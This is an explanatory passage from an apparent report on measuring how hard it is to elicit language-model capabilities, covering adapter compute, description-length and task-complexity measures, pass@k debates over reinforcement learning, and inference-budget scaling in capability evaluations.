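Freezing nearly all of a model's weights saves only about a third of the computation in training. Of the roughly six operations per parameter that training takes for each token, about two run the model, two trace its error back through the layers, and two work out how each weight should change. Freezing removes only the last two. The model still has to process every example in full, so training 13 parameters takes far more than a millionth of the computation needed to train 13 million. Freezing also saves a good deal of memory, which may allow the work to run on cheaper hardware.

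Reinforcement learning also requires the model to generate many attempts. To train 13 parameters in the GSM8K experiments, the model made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems and went through the set three times, producing 90,000 answers of up to 4,096 tokens each. Someone also had to supply a correct answer to every problem so that a program could score the attempts.

Searching for good training settings multiplies the amount of training needed. Small adapters need different learning rates from large ones, so Morris and colleagues tried seven rates at each size and averaged the results over three random seeds. If they ran every combination on GSM8K, each point on the curve took 21 training runs and about 1.9 million answers. A curve with six points would take more than 11 million answers. Limited-parameter fine-tuning takes less computation per run but needs many runs. Kane and colleagues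 used 993 runs and about 291 processor-hours on the five purpose-built models alone, and about 541 processor-hours in the whole study.

Once somebody publishes the 13 trained numbers, nobody else has to repeat this work. The numbers fit in a text message, and anyone who has the same model and TinyLoRA's fixed random matrices can install them without any data or training. The parameter count stays at 13 even though an attacker who finds the numbers online has almost no work left to do.

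## Measuring how many bits of information are needed

Counting examples or parameters doesn't measure how much information each one carries. Two 2026 papers propose measuring this information directly, in bits. Donoway and colleagues measure how much generally useful information a model absorbs from its training examples, while Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the length of the shortest program that gets the model to do the task.

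### From prediction errors to bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a training question a probability of one in eight. Telling it the answer takes 3 bits, because three halvings reduce eight equal possibilities to one. In general,

bits for an answer = −log₂(probability the model gave to that answer).

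Training software already calculates this quantity, usually in a different unit, because it is the loss that fine-tuning is meant to reduce. An evaluator can therefore take the loss from ordinary training logs and convert it to bits.

Donoway and colleagues explain the next step with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and have agreed exactly how to train it. Both have the same set of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She wants Bob to have the same fine-tuned model she has, but sending him the weights could take billions of bits, so she sends the answers instead.

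For the first question, Alice and Bob both look at the model's prediction, and Alice sends just enough bits for Bob to work out the right answer from the prediction. Both then train their copies of the model on that answer, which keeps the copies identical, and move on to the next question. As the model improves, its predictions get closer to the answers and Alice sends fewer bits. Alice has to encode each answer before the model trains on it, because afterwards the model might have memorized it.

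The total that Alice sends is the *prequential minimum description length*. It overstates what the model has learned, because some of those bits went on details that no amount of training would make predictable, such as which of two equally good words a translator happened to choose. To remove them, the evaluator measures the trained model's average loss on new examples and subtracts that amount for every training example. The remainder is the *excess description length* (EDL):

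EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L.

Here n is the number of training examples, ℓᵢ is the loss on the i-th example just before the model trains on it, and L is the average loss on new examples after training.

Two invented models show how much EDL can differ. Model A trains on five examples, which take 3.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 bits to encode, and ends with a test loss of 0.4 bits. The total is 4.7 bits, so its EDL is 4.7 − 5 × 0.4 = 2.7 bits. Model B needs 1,000 examples to reach the same test loss, and they take 1.4 bits each on average, so its EDL is 1,400 − 1,000 × 0.4 = 1,000 bits. The two models now predict new answers equally well, but B had to absorb about 370 times as much information.

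Almost all of A's 2.7 bits came from the first example. Donoway and colleagues use a simplified mathematical case to explain how this can happen. Suppose a model could respond to a task in eight ways, each of which gives a different answer to the first training question. Specifying the right answer then takes 3 bits, and once the model has seen it, only one way of responding is left. The model could already do the task, and the 3 bits were needed only to identify which of its existing abilities was wanted.

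In another toy example, the answers are random. The model may memorise all of them, but this doesn't help it with new questions, so the total and the amount subtracted are equal on average and EDL is zero. An evaluator can therefore check the measurement by shuffling the answers in the training data and measuring again. If EDL stays well above zero, something is wrong with the measurement.

### What else changes the figure

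EDL is useful only alongside the model's scores before and after training, because a low EDL doesn't by itself mean that a capability was easy to bring out. A model that could already do the task well has an EDL near zero, and so does a model that learned nothing. Stopping training early can also lower EDL, because the test loss, which the evaluator subtracts, is still high. A comparison between models should use the same target score for both.

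EDL can be negative. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.5 bits on each of 100 training examples, but then trains on them so many times that its test loss rises to 0.7 bits. Its EDL is 50 − 70 = −20 bits, which means the training made it worse at the task. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is zero or more on average if the training and test examples are drawn independently from the same source and no training step makes the model worse, on average, on new examples. Very large training steps or memorisation can break the second condition. Even when both conditions hold, a single run can have a slightly negative EDL by chance.

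EDL also depends on the training method. If the evaluator uses a tenth of the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, the model improves more slowly and later examples take more bits to encode. This raises EDL even if the final test loss is the same. Larger batches have a similar effect because the model encodes every example in a batch before training on any of them. If model A took all five examples as one batch, and each needed as many bits as the first, the total would be 15 bits and EDL would be 13 instead of 2.7, assuming the same final test loss. Two laboratories with different training methods could easily get EDLs that differ this much, even with the same model and data.

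Extra passes through the data don't add to the total, because Alice sends each answer only once. Passes that lower the test loss raise EDL, because the model has learned more from the same answers. If further training lowered A's test loss to 0.3 bits, its EDL would rise to 3.2.

The order of the examples also changes the result of a single run, though not the average over many random orders. Evaluators should use the same order for every model or average over several, and report the spread. The uncertainty per example shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples, so a figure from five examples is very rough. This is a problem for measuring elicitation, which often takes only a few examples.

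Donoway and colleagues have so far worked out EDL only for supervised fine-tuning. It would apply, for example, when Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama on sample solutions, but not to the reinforcement learning they did before and after.

### Telling elicitation from teaching

EDL could let evaluators measure whether training elicits a capability or teaches it. According to Donoway and colleagues, the clearest sign is how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. In elicitation, it falls from the start because the first few examples provide nearly all the information the model needs. It rises at first in teaching, and falls only after the model has learned most of what the task requires.

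Their toy model of teaching shows why. A task depends on K separate facts, each training example reveals one of them at random, and knowing a fact saves Δ bits on every question that uses it. Then

EDL per example = (K × Δ ÷ n) × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)].

The table applies this formula to an invented task with 100 facts worth 3 bits each. For comparison, it includes a model that needs only a 3-bit hint, which it gets from the first example.

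| Training examples | Hint only: total EDL | Hint only: EDL per example | 100 facts: total EDL | 100 facts: EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 bits | 0.30 | 1.4 bits | 0.14 |
| 100 | 3 bits | 0.03 | 79 bits | 0.79 |
| 179 | 3 bits | 0.017 | 160 bits | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 3 bits | 0.003 | 300 bits | 0.30 |

With ten examples, the model that has to learn 100 facts has the lower EDL. It has seen at most ten of the facts, so it still fails most test questions and has learned little of general use. A single low EDL from a small data set is not evidence of elicitation, so the evaluator has to look at the whole curve of EDL against data set size.

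The curve also has to start with few enough examples to show any initial rise. In this case, EDL per example peaks at 179 examples, when the model has seen about 83 of the 100 facts. An evaluator who began with 200 examples would see only the fall and wrongly conclude that training had elicited the capability.

Output format can cause the same mistake. If the model has to write "The answer is 12" instead of "12", it learns the phrase from the first few examples, which can make EDL per example fall before the model has learned any of the arithmetic. Donoway and colleagues expect such a dip during teaching, although the simplified calculation in their appendix gives an initial rise. Counting only the bits in the answer itself, or teaching the format beforehand, avoids the mistake.

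A broad test can hide a narrow capability. If a model learns a rule that saves 5 bits per question but applies to only 1% of the questions, the average saving is 0.05 bits per question. Someone worried about one dangerous skill should measure EDL on questions about that skill, not on a general science test.

### What the experiments found

Real models learn in messier ways than this theory describes. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports the experiments that accompany the theory. Donoway and colleagues summarise the main experiments, which used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, following instructions and multi-step reasoning.

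The predicted curves appeared across these models and tasks. In elicitation, EDL per token fell steadily as the data set grew, while in teaching it rose at first. When a capability was already present, a few bits in a single example often unlocked a large share of the model's best performance. Teaching a model to perform comparably took orders of magnitude more information. Shuffling the answers brought EDL close to zero, as expected.

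In the most persuasive experiment, researchers first taught a model a skill that the target task required, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, and then measured EDL on the target task. A task that had looked like teaching now looked like elicitation, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. This is good evidence that the curves reflect what the model knew beforehand, because the researchers had added that knowledge themselves. However, as with password-locked models, freshly trained knowledge may be unusually easy to bring out.

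Small adapters also help distinguish elicitation from teaching. An adapter with too few parameters for the information it has to absorb does worse than full fine-tuning. This began at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter in elicitation, and at more than 1 bit in teaching. An adapter with a million parameters would therefore reach its limit at 10,000 to 100,000 bits in elicitation, but only above a million bits in teaching. Donoway and colleagues suggest that the limit is lower in elicitation because there is little new structure for the adapter to store, but they consider the thresholds' theoretical basis and exact values open questions.

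A grader could use these results to sort each model and task into one of three classes. The capability was probably dormant if EDL per token falls from the smallest data set onwards and small adapters reach their limit below 0.1 bits per parameter. It was probably absent if EDL per token rises first and the limit is above 1 bit per parameter. Any other result would be undecided. Nobody seems to have tested this as a grading rule. Many results might be undecided, because the same fine-tuning run can elicit some parts of a skill and teach others.

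### The shortest program that does the task

EDL applies only when someone trains the model, so it can't compare fine-tuning with a good prompt. *Task complexity*, the measure that Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose, covers both. They define a task as a set of possible inputs, the probability of each input, and a rule for scoring the outputs. The complexity of a task for a given model and target score is

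the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the target score when it has access to the model.

The program has to contain everything else it needs, so any prompt, training examples or adapter weights count towards its length. To make this practical, Vergara-Browne and colleagues write their programs in Python and don't count the model or the standard software libraries. Someone could abuse this rule by hiding the solution in a library, but the researchers did not.

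There are three kinds of program. The first contains a prompt with a few solved examples and possibly an explanation of the task. The second contains training data and fine-tunes the model each time the program runs. The third contains the trained weights of an adapter, stored at 16 bits per parameter or, in one version, at a precision learned along with the weights.

Programs that contain training data use the same method as Alice and Bob. Before the model trains on a batch, the program's author compresses that batch using the model's predictions, so text the model predicts well takes up little space. When the program runs, it decompresses a batch, trains the model on it, and uses the improved model to decompress the next. Unlike Alice, the author also has to include the questions, because the program has no other source for them.

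Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three open models: SmolLM3 with 3 billion parameters, and Olmo3 with 7 billion and 32 billion. The tasks were school mathematics from GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and following instructions that a program can check, such as using only lower-case letters. Before adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the larger Olmo3's score to 72.2%. In translation, 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which rates how closely a translation matches a reference from 0 to 100. In instruction-following, all three models reached their best scores with programs of a few megabytes.

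Much of the length of the shortest programs is Python code. The script for a prompt takes 3,704 bits by itself. If the two programs above used prompts, as most of the shortest ones did, the compressed prompts took up only about 650 bits for mathematics and 290 for translation. Those figures are probably closer to the amount of information the models needed.

Prompts worked best among the shortest programs, training data among medium-length ones, and adapters among the longest. Gains soon shrank as programs got longer. The larger Olmo3 needed a program of about 1.2 million bits to score 78.4% in mathematics, 275 times as long as the one that scored 72.2%, and even the largest programs did not score much higher. The target score can therefore change a task's measured complexity far more than the choice of model does.

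Vergara-Browne and colleagues call a model adaptable to a task, for a given length and target score, if some program no longer than that length reaches the target. This is close to an elicitation grade, since a grader would only have to choose a few lengths as boundaries. The researchers report the whole curve instead, because they see no principled way to choose boundaries.

### Before and after post-training

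Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared how SmolLM3 and the smaller Olmo3 performed with random weights, after pretraining and after post-training. With random weights, Olmo3 never scored above 1.1% in mathematics, however long the program. After pretraining, it could reach 67.6%, which required a program of about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes). Its best score for following instructions, 68.5%, required about 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes). SmolLM3's mathematics score levelled off at 58.4% only with a program of about 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes).

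After post-training, SmolLM3 could reach 82.8% in mathematics, up from 58.4%, and 70.5% in following instructions, up from 49.6%. For both post-trained models, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that less than a kilobyte is enough after post-training, compared with megabytes or gigabytes before it, although 10,000 bits is 1.25 kilobytes.

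Post-training therefore moves most of the work of elicitation from the user to the developer. SmolLM3's post-training used about 150 gigabytes of text, none of which counts towards the length of a later program because its effects are already in the weights. The pretrained and post-trained versions of a model need separate grades, even though they share the same pretraining. The difference between a program of kilobytes and one of megabytes could matter a good deal to a developer deciding which version to publish.

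The size of the drop is less certain because both models' post-training included training data for both tests. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the drop. It might have been much smaller for a task that post-training had not covered.

The gigabyte figure is also almost certainly too high. SmolLM3 has about 3 billion parameters, which take up about 48 billion bits at 16 bits each, so a 50-billion-bit program is about the size of a complete retrained model. But the mathematics training data takes up only about 30 million bits. A program that contained the data and could repeat the training exactly would be over a thousand times shorter. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use a similar argument against an earlier method, which stores the changes from fine-tuning at one bit per parameter. For SmolLM3 that would take about 3 billion bits, a hundred times as many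 as the data.

### Why nobody can find the true minimum

The gigabyte figure is an extreme case of a general problem: nobody can calculate the length of the shortest program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove this by showing that task complexity includes, as a special case, the problem of finding the shortest program that prints a given text. Mathematicians have known since the 1960s that no general procedure can solve that problem.

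The usual proof works by contradiction. Suppose such a procedure existed. Someone could then write a short program that goes through all possible texts and prints the first one that no program under a million bits can print. But this program is far shorter than a million bits and prints that text, so the procedure can't exist.

An evaluator also could not try every program. More than 10¹³⁰⁰ programs are shorter than the 4,358-bit one for Olmo3. Some would run forever, and no general method can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow.

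The reported lengths are therefore upper bounds, and there are several reasons to think shorter programs exist. Vergara-Browne and colleagues shrank the weights by about 20% with an ordinary zip program, but left this step out of their reported results because it took too long. Storing 16 bits per parameter may be even more wasteful than that suggests. *How much can language models memorize?* estimates that GPT-type models can hold only about 3.6 bits of information per parameter, though small adapters may behave differently.

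Much smaller adapters might also help. The 13 trained parameters that improved Qwen's mathematics would add 208 bits to a program, plus the code to apply them. Specifying Olmo-3-7B's two opening tokens would take about 33 bits, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for shorter programs by combining a small amount of training data with a few trained parameters. The combination did no better than either one alone, and they could not tell whether their programs were already close to the minimum length or combining the two was a poor idea.

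EDL doesn't have this computability problem, because the evaluator calculates it from a finished training run. But like a count of examples, it gives only an upper bound on what is needed.

### Bits of help while the model works

An earlier measure, *bits of expert help*, counts the information a human expert has to give a model during a task for the model to complete it. Google DeepMind used this measure in its 2024 evaluations of dangerous capabilities. For example, an expert who picks the best of eight suggested next steps supplies up to 3 bits. A model that comes close gets some credit, whereas a pass-or-fail test would record only a failure.

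The help can also come from another model. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a weaker model could catch up with a stronger one that gave it at most ten bits of help, as much as ten yes-or-no answers can carry. The help closed 23 to 72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7 to 38% on harder ones.

These figures can't show that the weaker model had the ability all along, because a few bits may be enough to give the answer away. Two bits identify the right option in a four-option multiple-choice question, even if the model knows nothing about the subject. Such help also applies to only one problem, whereas a prompt or an adapter works for every later problem.

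The bits in these measures are thus not interchangeable:

| Measure | What counts towards the total | What is free |
|---|---|---|
| Excess description length | Information in the training answers that improves predictions on new questions | The questions, the training method, the computation |
| Task complexity | The whole program, including any prompt, training data or adapter weights | The model, the software libraries, the work of finding the program |
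| Bits of expert help | Guidance that a person gives during a task | The expert's training and time |
| Bits of help from a stronger model | Guidance that the other model gives during a task | The stronger model and its computation |

The results for Model A differ widely depending on the measure. Its EDL is 2.7 bits, and Alice has to send 4.7 bits. A program that did the same training would also have to contain the questions and a Python script, and the shortest script Vergara-Browne and colleagues used is 2,080 bits. If a grader reserved the easiest grade for anything under 1,000 bits, Model A would qualify by EDL, but no model could qualify using their programs.

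## Measuring money, time and computation at use

People who want a model to do something are limited by money, time or skilled help rather than by bits, so measures of these come closest to capturing what stops them. These measures need careful interpretation, however, because a model's results may keep improving for as long as someone pays to run it.

### Fixing the score or fixing the spending

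In a July 2026 note on measures of model ability, METR starts from a curve of a model's score against the money, time or tokens used. An evaluator can fix the amount used and report the score, which METR calls *score at fixed expenditure*. The evaluator can also fix a target score and report the least amount needed to reach it, which METR calls *expenditure at fixed score* and which is an elicitation cost.

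Suppose a model scores 40% when the evaluator spends $1 per task, 55% at $10 and 62% at $100. The evaluator can report the score at a fixed budget, such as 55% at $10, or the lowest tested budget that reaches a target score, which is $100 for a target of 60%. For a target of 70%, METR's measure gives no finite number, so the evaluator should record "more than $100". Averaging that with other results as if it were $100 would make the model's capabilities look easier to elicit than they are. The median can still be calculated if more than half of the results are finite.

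METR describes a common practice of reporting the score at the plateau, where more spending adds little. If the curve never levels off, the score at fixed expenditure depends on an arbitrary choice of budget. The evaluator can then report the slope as well. In the example, the first tenfold increase in spending adds 15 points and the second adds seven. Expenditure at fixed score is still well defined on a rising curve, provided the model reaches the target, which is a good reason to base a grade on it. Using more than one target helps, because a new model may be only slightly cheaper than its predecessor at an easy target and yet reach a hard one that its predecessor could not reach at any budget.

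Evaluators often save money by running a model once with a large budget and recording the score it had reached at each smaller budget. METR warns that these scores can differ from those of a run with a small budget, since a model told it had only $1 to spend might work differently. METR also wants evaluators to count the cost of everything else the task requires, such as running an experiment, along with the cost of running the model.

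### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to spend more is to ask again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

At a success rate of 1%, about 69 attempts give an even chance of at least one success, and about 230 give a 90% chance. The first success takes 100 attempts on average. If an attempt costs five cents, a success costs $5 on average, the price of one attempt divided by the success rate.

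Repeated attempts help only someone who can recognise a correct answer. A programmer can run each attempt against a set of tests. A person who wants a letter translated into a language he can't read will have 230 translations and no way to choose among them. An expert who can judge the answers may still find it too slow. At ten minutes each, 100 answers take about 17 hours to check, and that time costs far more than $5. Taking the most common answer doesn't help either when the right one turns up only once in a hundred attempts.

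An average success rate can also be misleading. A model that scores 1% on 100 problems might have a 1% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, or it might always solve one problem and never solve the other 99. With 230 attempts per problem, it would solve about 90 problems in the first case and only one in the second. Evaluators should count successes separately for each problem.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

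*Pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In 2025 it became central to a dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches models to reason or only makes them more likely to give answers they could already produce. The Countdown experiments used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' performance in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained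 version did. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made correct answers more likely without adding new ones. To rule out lucky guesses, they read the original model's reasoning on the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions (distillation) raised pass@k at every number of attempts.

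If they are right, reinforcement learning is a form of elicitation, and pass@k gives a rough measure, before that training, of how much there is to elicit. Other papers have reproduced the pattern itself. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found it in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports that on a leg-counting puzzle, a trained model solved 28% of questions in one attempt and its original solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts, the original solved 40% and the trained model only 30%. The original's chance of success must have varied widely between questions, because with a 4% chance on every question it would have solved nearly all of them in 1,024 attempts.

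The main objection is that a model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as successful only if another model judged the reasoning correct too. By this standard, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed ahead of the original on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts. It showed no improvement on Minerva, perhaps because its training covered only mathematics with whole-number answers and Minerva contains a lot of physics. The judge was a small model whose verdicts were sometimes inconsistent, so Wen and colleagues had it check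 each solution several times and reviewed some of the verdicts by hand. Yue and colleagues' reading of solutions supports the opposite conclusion, but it covered few problems.

Other researchers looked for problems that the original model never solved. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a four-billion-parameter Qwen model failed every puzzle of one type in 128 attempts, then solved them all after reinforcement learning in stages. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that works with images solved none of the harder mazes in up to 512 attempts. After training, it solved about 10% of the mazes with two turns.

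Repeated failure doesn't fully prove that a model lacks a capability. A problem that a model solves once in a hundred attempts has a 28% chance of going unsolved in 128. Bad luck at that rate can't explain failure on a whole family of puzzles, but a success rate of one in a million would produce the same result as no capability at all, and training may involve enough attempts to find and reward such rare successes. For a user, a capability that takes a million attempts is effectively absent unless a program can check the answers.

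Two studies from June 2026 suggest that the usual training method explains much of the disagreement. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. For each model, they took problems it solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then used reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than for the original models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. But the teacher's solutions may have taught the models something new, so this doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone.

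*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) used no teacher. Some problems that the original model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training, even though pass@256 fell overall. The paper attributes the fall to too much training on problems the model could already solve. When the experimenters trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* suggests this may work because reinforcement learning combines steps the model can already do into solutions it could not have found before.

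*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls it unresolved whether reinforcement learning elicits capabilities or teaches them, and suggests that the answer depends on how close the original model is to solving the task. This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence. A grader can count a capability as dormant if the original model shows it within a few hundred attempts that somebody can afford to make and check. If the capability appears only after reinforcement learning, the grader should record how much money, time and computation the training took, and leave open whether the training elicited the capability or taught it.

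### What larger budgets bring out

A model can also do more computation in a single attempt by reasoning for longer, using tools and correcting its mistakes. In the AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let 12 leading models use much more computation than most published tests allow. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, and when the run grew too long for its memory, it replaced the earlier part with a summary. In half of the runs on the first five benchmarks in the table, the researchers told the model after each submission whether it was right. They gave no such feedback in the other half.

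| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain over usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench | Work on a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
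| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |
| Cyber CTFs | 71 short hacking tasks | Not given | 50 million | Not given; all ten models still improving |
| The Last Ones | One simulated attack in 32 steps | Not given | 100 million | Not given; three of five models still improving |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath test had only 12 problems. The gains on software are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a rise of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks when the budget increases from one million to ten million tokens.

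HealthBench scores hardly changed with 625 times the usual budget. But a model's best submission scored about 14 points higher than its first, and models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Only someone who can identify the best answer can get those extra points, and if a separate program identifies it, some of the gain is due to that program. Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25 points for models that were told whether each answer was right and nine points for models that weren't. The same model may therefore be much easier to elicit for an actor who can reliably check answers than for one who can't.

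How the actor divides the budget also affects performance. Ten short runs on Humanity's Last Exam solved 61% of the questions, compared with 42% for one long run that used the same total number of tokens. On FrontierMath the difference was under three points on average, and three of the newer models did better with one long run. An evaluator who tries only one way of dividing the budget may overestimate the budget needed to reach a target.

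### Why small budgets understate newer models

The number of tokens a model needs grows with the time the task would take a skilled person. AISI estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. This has little effect on an older model, which would probably have failed those tasks anyway, but a newer model may run out of tokens on tasks it could have finished.

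AISI measured this with time horizons, the length of task (in skilled human time) that a model completes 80% of the time. On its hacking tasks, the best models had a horizon of about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the horizon grew about 60% faster when AISI measured it at the larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues could compare model generations on six benchmarks. Newer models solved more tasks on all six and solved them more reliably on five. Two models that perform similarly at a small budget could therefore belong in different grades at a larger one.

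If a grader counts tokens or dollars, a capability can look hard to elicit simply because the task is long. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates growth in computation due to larger tasks from growth in computation relative to the cost of human work. A measure in METR's note helps by dividing the human cost of reaching a score by the model's cost. Suppose a model does one job for $2 that a person would do for $20, and another for $200 that a person would do for $10,000. Running the model costs 100 times as much on the second job, but the ratio of human cost to model cost is 50, compared with 10 on the first.

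Large token budgets can also be inexpensive. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. About 8% of the tasks were solved only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million. Almost any attacker could afford this, though an evaluator who has to run many tasks several times will pay far more.

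Irregular recommends tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost usually falls as the budget for each run grows, then rises once the extra money mostly goes to runs that have already gone wrong. Suppose $1 runs succeed 2% of the time, $5 runs 25% and $20 runs 40%. A success then costs $50, $20 and $50 respectively, so repeated $5 runs are the cheapest. But the average doesn't show whether $5 runs can complete every task, and some tasks may be possible only with longer runs.

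### Earlier estimates of what elicitation adds

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for the benefits of different techniques. The *compute-equivalent gain* is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training computation to get the same improvement. In their toy example, a technique improves a model as much as training it with five times the computation would, so the gain is 5.

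To calculate a technique's compute-equivalent gain, one measures the model's score with and without the technique, estimates how much training computation would produce the higher score without it, and divides that estimate by the computation actually used to train the model. Davidson and colleagues applied this method to published results and reported the cost of setting up a technique separately from the cost of using it.

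| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training computation | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
| Fine-tuning the model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on some benchmarks | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
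| Training a second model to pick the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |

The researchers ran no experiments of their own, had little confidence in any single estimate and left out human labour. The gain measures how much a technique helps, but a grader wants to know how little effort is needed to bring a capability out. The figures are now mostly of historical interest. For example, developers have since trained step-by-step reasoning into their leading models, so users gain less by asking for it.

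The idea that computation at use can replace some training has held up better. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that a developer who uses a tenth of the training computation needs about 25 times as much computation at use to make up for it. But MIRI also found that scores eventually level off, and that models with more training did better at every budget.

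In 2024, METR tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks in programming, research and reasoning. The raw model succeeded on 5%, and the version that OpenAI had post-trained by June 2023 succeeded on 30%. METR then added better prompts and tools, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose among eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the success rate to 38%, but the gain could have been due to chance. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to get dramatically better performance from a model after competent post-training. However, its staff could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service and had spent just a day or two on prompts for the raw model.

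GPT-4's scores levelled off before it had used 500,000 tokens per task, so METR had little reason to try larger budgets. AISI now uses a hundred times as many tokens on its hacking tasks and still sees improvement. According to AISI and Irregular, larger budgets began to help with models released around November 2025, because earlier models tended to lose track of their work and waste the extra tokens. METR may well have been right about GPT-4, but evaluators can no longer assume that a well-trained model has little capability left to bring out.

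### Paying once and paying every time

The total cost of using a dormant capability has three parts:

total cost = finding a method + adapting the model + number of uses × cost of each use.

Suppose a team spends 200 hours and $5,000 finding out how to fine-tune a model for some task. Once the team publishes the method, anyone can repeat it for $300 and then get answers for one cent each. Without fine-tuning, a user has to make repeated attempts, at 50 cents per correct answer. Fine-tuning becomes cheaper overall after about 612 answers, so it makes sense for a firm that needs a million answers but not for a person who needs one.

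A grade based only on adaptation cost would put this capability at $300, even though anyone who can check the answers can get a correct one for 50 cents. Davidson and colleagues note that the cost of each use hardly matters to someone who only wants to show that a model can do something, but matters a great deal in large-scale deployment. Reinforcement learning often trades a one-time training cost for fewer attempts later.

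Finding a method tends to take mostly skilled work, which is easy to leave out of an estimate. The Faroese specification allows each writer 40 hours and $100 of hardware. At $50 an hour, the work would cost $2,000, twenty times as much as the hardware. Wei and colleagues needed 0.72 processor-hours for their quickest result with Evo 2, but that figure also excludes the time of the people who prepared the data. Converting hours to dollars makes totals easy to compare, but it hides that some attackers can't hire a virologist at any price, so evaluators should also report the hours for each kind of skill.

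Working hours differ from waiting time as well. Someone with enough hardware can run 230 attempts at once and get the answers in about the time one attempt takes, whereas the steps of a long run have to happen one after another. An actor in a hurry may prefer many short attempts even if they cost more in total.

Publication can suddenly lower the cost of bringing out a capability. In the example, the first team spends $5,300 and 200 hours of skilled work to get an answer from the fine-tuned model. Once the method is published, everyone else pays $300. If somebody also publishes the fine-tuned weights, the next user pays one cent. A grader should report the resources needed to discover a method separately from those needed to repeat it, and recalculate the grade when a method or an adapted model becomes public.

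## Checking what a successful or failed attempt shows

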